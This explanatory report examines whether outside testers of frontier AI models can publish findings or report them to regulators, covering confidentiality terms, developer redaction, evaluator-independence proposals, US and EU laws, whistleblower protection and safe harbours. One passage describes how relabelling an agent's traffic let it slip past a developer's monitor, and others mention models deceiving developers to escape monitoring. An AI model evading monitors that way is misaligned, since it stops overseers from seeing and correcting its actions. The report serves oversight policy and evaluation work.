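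## Can testers publish their concerns or take them to the authorities?

Most outside testers can't freely publish what they learn about an unreleased model because they sign confidentiality agreements. The developer usually reads their report before it is published and sometimes has the right to block it. A tester can write to a government agency, but doing so may break the agreement, and American whistleblower laws protect employees much better than outsiders.

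### What the agreements allow

METR attaches notes on independence to some of its reports, and these give an unusually clear public view of the terms testers accept.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard confidentiality agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these staff would check for confidential material and not interfere with the conclusions about safety, and METR says they kept to it. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI could legally block METR's other conclusions about risk.

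A veto like that could have removed much of the report. METR's view that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research was based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, and its remarks about concealed misbehaviour were based partly on incidents OpenAI had described to it. After the launch, METR could have rerun its own tests on the public model, but it had no other source for the incidents.

The cuts METR has described are much smaller. In its GPT-5 report, METR cut details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report it sent OpenAI before the launch, according to Sato. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still lost useful information, because the exact wording of an assurance can determine how much it covers.

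METR made one material edit to its gpt-oss post, removing the comparison between drafts at OpenAI's request. METR kept its complaint that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High, but readers could no longer see part of the evidence for how OpenAI had responded to that complaint. Removing evidence can weaken the case for a tester's conclusions even when the conclusions stay the same.

### Why developers want to read reports first

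Some findings are dangerous to publish immediately. In March 2026, METR found that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic so that the monitor no longer covered it, as Charnock and colleagues describe in their paper on embedded assessments. A short delay is easy to justify in a case like this, because publishing the detail before the flaw is fixed would show an intruder or a misbehaving model how to avoid the monitor. Once it is fixed, publication could help other companies find the same mistake.

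Other information is commercially valuable. Anthropic says it can't publicly share details of its computing power and training, for example, and that it wants evaluators to see such material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

Review also makes developers more willing to share technical details because they can trust testers not to leak them, which is why METR supports it. If every tester could publish everything, developers might show testers only what they were willing to make public. Review also helps correct factual errors. METR sent the companies in its Frontier Risk Report a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy after reading their comments.

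None of these reasons requires giving the developer a veto over the tester's conclusions. A developer can check a report for secrets without being able to stop the tester from calling a model dangerous.

### What review can hide

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders employee-like access. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were concerned about their trade secrets. Two days after that, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A company can do both, by letting a tester publish its results while removing much of the evidence. Anthropic did roughly this with METR's October assessment of how fast AI was speeding up the company's research.

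A developer's right to object can also influence a report before anyone exercises it. Besides leaving some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies' capabilities or safety. Readers may have lost more useful information through that restraint than through the omitted claims, since a customer or legislator would want to know which company is worst at monitoring its models. Someone comparing drafts from before and after review would not notice the restraint, because METR never wrote the comparisons down.

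Charnock and colleagues warn that if the public hears only that a review took place, people may take the company's participation as evidence that its practices are adequate. They also give the example of a near miss that caused no harm but revealed an important weakness. A developer could argue fairly plausibly that a short public summary has no room for it.

### A report the companies could not veto

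METR negotiated better terms for the Frontier Risk Report, its study of AI agents inside four companies. The companies had no right to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy and made clear that it was not asking for permission.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it left out several interesting supporting details without telling readers where. Any company could withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its information.

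METR gave no sign that a company had withdrawn in this way, but the option could badly distort an industry report. Suppose ten companies take part and the evaluator finds serious problems at four of them. If three of those four withdraw, the published report shows serious problems at one of seven companies, or about 14%, when the true rate was 40%. Naming every company at the start would fix this while revealing little confidential information, though fewer companies might agree to take part.

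METR also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the non-public evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

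### How much should a developer be able to cut?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and included limits on what a company could remove from their reports. Later that month the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, published stricter conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, who would benefit from the terms.

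| Proposal | What the developer could cut | Limits on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, as Charnock and colleagues summarise him | Security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive information, and other parties' confidential information | No cutting a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Material that threatens critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | A time limit on redaction, narrower confidentiality agreements and direct contact between evaluators and the board |
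| Charnock and colleagues | Narrowly defined sensitive information | The evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any cut matters to its conclusions |

Under the proposals, embarrassment is not a reason to cut anything, but they differ in how easily a company could cite another reason to hide something embarrassing. "Commercially sensitive" is broad enough to cover proof that a safeguard fails, since that proof could drive customers away. That argument would be harder to make under the Forum's phrase, "critical interests in intellectual property". Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, could be another loophole in Amodei's version if a company has its lawyers commission the investigation of every serious incident.

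Charnock and colleagues' requirement that evaluators state whether a cut is material is probably the most useful safeguard in the table. It reveals no secrets, and it works even when the two sides disagree about whether the cut was justified. A company would gain less by removing an awkward passage if readers learned that the missing text had changed the evaluator's opinion.

How much to publish is a separate choice. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from publishing nothing, to a bare statement that the review happened, to a summary of findings, to a detailed report with the evidence. For Anthropic's monitor, a bare statement would have disclosed only that METR had tested the company's monitoring in March. A summary might have added that METR found a gap in coverage. Only a detailed report would have explained how a relabelled agent got past the monitor, which is the part another company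 could learn from.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would suppress the findings the public most needs. In their final recommendations, they call for guarantees that developers cannot block publication. Real agreements do not yet offer such guarantees. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the project's scope and terms.

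Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the developer state what it believes about the safety of its models, that evaluators try to verify or refute each claim, and that the results go into a public report. If the developer published its list of claims before the work began, readers would easily notice any claim the report left without a verdict.

### The invitation to come back

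Redaction rules don't help much if evaluators censor themselves to keep their access. To address this, the Forum's letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, when they reach unflattering conclusions. It also calls for funding that would continue after a bad report. Payments could not depend on the findings, and evaluators could not belong to AI companies or do other significant business with them.

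These conditions build on AEF-1, the Forum's earlier standard for independent evaluations, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to adopt. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman harshly criticizes the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), arguing that its check on employment misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.

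That last objection is the hardest to answer, because a company that doesn't invite an evaluator back can blame the launch schedule, and nobody could prove that it was retaliating. A rule against retaliation works better when the evaluator already has something the company could take away, such as a two-year contract. It would work better still if someone other than the developer chose the evaluators, but none of the laws below requires that.

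### What the laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific rules on outside testing. It is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

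Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models. A company can skip outside testing only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also requires "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out in their study of model access that it never specifies what this means in practice.

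A tester's findings can reach the regulator under the Code. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which must include any available reports from their outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality terms permit. A strict enough agreement could therefore keep a full report from the AI Office. The Code separately requires companies to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

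California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could satisfy both rules with very little outside testing if it disclosed this honestly. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

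California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must also accept incident reports from the public, so an outside tester could file one. But the law defines incidents narrowly. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count, but not if it did so in a test designed to produce that behaviour, so much of what Apollo found in Claude Opus 4 would not count.

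SB 53 goes further for models used only inside a company, requiring developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither this law nor the EU Code specifies what companies should disclose about these models. An official who receives a summary may have no easy way to tell whether an outside tester disagreed with it.

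New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows California's approach closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California, New York does not require an annual outside audit.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties and to hire one every year to "perform an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". This duty is firmer than California's, but the auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law, not whether its model is safe. A company with weak safety rules might therefore pass by following them carefully. The company also chooses its auditor.

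Federal legislation could override state laws. A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026 would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation and steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

### Whom do whistleblower laws protect?

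Whistleblower laws usually prohibit employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger. SB 53 added protections for employees who work on catastrophic risk at AI developers. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and the developer may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

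Outside testers are not the developer's employees, and California's SB 53 does not extend its whistleblower protections to contractors or to unpaid advisers who help assess risks. SB 1047, an earlier AI bill, would have protected both groups, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The protection in other places depends on a tester's legal relationship with the company.

| Person | California SB 53 | New York labour law | EU Whistleblower Directive |
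|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own risk staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual paid as a contractor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unpaid individual tester | No | Probably not | Probably, as a volunteer |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | No | Probably not against the developer | Probably, if the evaluator counts as a contractor |

New York's general whistleblower law covers individuals who work as independent contractors. The European directive is broader and also covers self-employed people, volunteers and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Nobody can sign away its protections in a confidentiality agreement. In some circumstances, it also protects people who go public, for example if they reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if the public is in imminent danger.

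A 2016 federal law also protects American testers. It makes an individual immune from liability under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This applies to anyone, paid or not. But because the statute refers to liability under trade secret law, a developer might still argue that the tester had broken a contract. The law also doesn't stop a developer from ending the relationship.

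Most of these laws also cover only concerns about a violation or a specific danger. Nathan Labenz, who considered contacting a member of Congress in 2022, was worried mainly about OpenAI's plans for later models. That worry would be difficult to present as either one, even under today's laws. Published safety frameworks make it somewhat easier to identify a violation. If a Californian developer breaks a commitment in its framework, it may be breaking SB 53, and a tester who notices can report that.

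### Safe harbour

Testers also risk lawsuits and account bans for the testing itself. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, which is what jailbreak testers do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

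Legal protection for testers is an idea from computer security. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to take legal action over it. If a company threatens everyone who finds a flaw, fewer people will report flaws to it, and criminals will still look for them.

Testers who examine a model before release usually have permission to attack it. They face more legal risk when they report what they found. In the embedded assessment paper, Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a safe harbour in the testing contract, covering both the agreed tests and reports made through the agreed process. The contract would also preserve any whistleblowing rights and explain what happens if a court orders the evaluator to hand over its records.

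Clauses that protect evaluators are hard to draft. An evaluator with permission to attack a monitoring system might find a password to the stored model weights, the files that make up the model. Trying the password would show how serious the flaw is, but would probably exceed the agreed scope. A good clause would tell the evaluator to stop and report the password immediately, and would protect them for having found it. If the clause is vague, evaluators might be too nervous to test anything near the limits of that scope.

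Europe has already adopted part of this idea. Signatories to the EU Code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they give access to monitor released models, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. For instance, evaluators must not deliberately endanger the public or use their findings to threaten the company. A signatory normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. This is a much stronger right to publish than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it covers only the monitoring of released models, so a tester with an early checkpoint can't rely on it.

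A safe harbour protects testers only while they follow the agreed process. A tester who goes to a journalist because they have decided the process has failed would generally lose that protection and have to rely on whistleblower law instead.

### Should testers have a route to government?

Some testers, such as UK AISI and CAISI, work for a government, so public officials know at once if they find a dangerous ability. Neither body is a regulator with the power to forbid a release, however. An independent evaluator can also speak to legislators about its published work or general findings. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has testified about misaligned AI in the US Senate. Such testimony can influence legislation, but it isn't a way to deliver confidential evidence about one company's next model.

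Charnock and colleagues suggest that testing contracts could let evaluators go to the authorities when the company's own oversight fails. The evaluator could send an agency a tailored, largely unredacted report. The contract would name the agency, set the threshold for reporting and list anything the evaluator still had to leave out.

The main argument for letting evaluators report to a government agency is that it may be able to investigate or order a fix, whereas everyone else they can turn to either works for the company or has no power over it. A private report to an agency is also safer than a public one when the finding includes instructions a criminal could use. And a company has more reason to settle a serious dispute early if it knows the dispute might reach a regulator.

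The main argument against testers reporting concerns to the authorities is that developers could refuse them access. While testing remains voluntary, a developer that expects to be reported may choose friendlier testers or none, and the problems would then stay hidden from everyone. An agency could also misread a technical report or leak it. Charnock and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a later step.

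Their caution makes sense for a contract clause, but less so for a law. If the law requires outside testing, as the Illinois audit rule does in a limited way, a company can't avoid scrutiny by declining to take part. It can still look for a lenient evaluator, but it would gain less by doing so if every evaluator had a legal right to report serious dangers.

Federal testing in the United States remains voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The agreements created a channel for reporting findings, such as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but gave the government no power to stop a launch. In 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November agreements with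 four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible.
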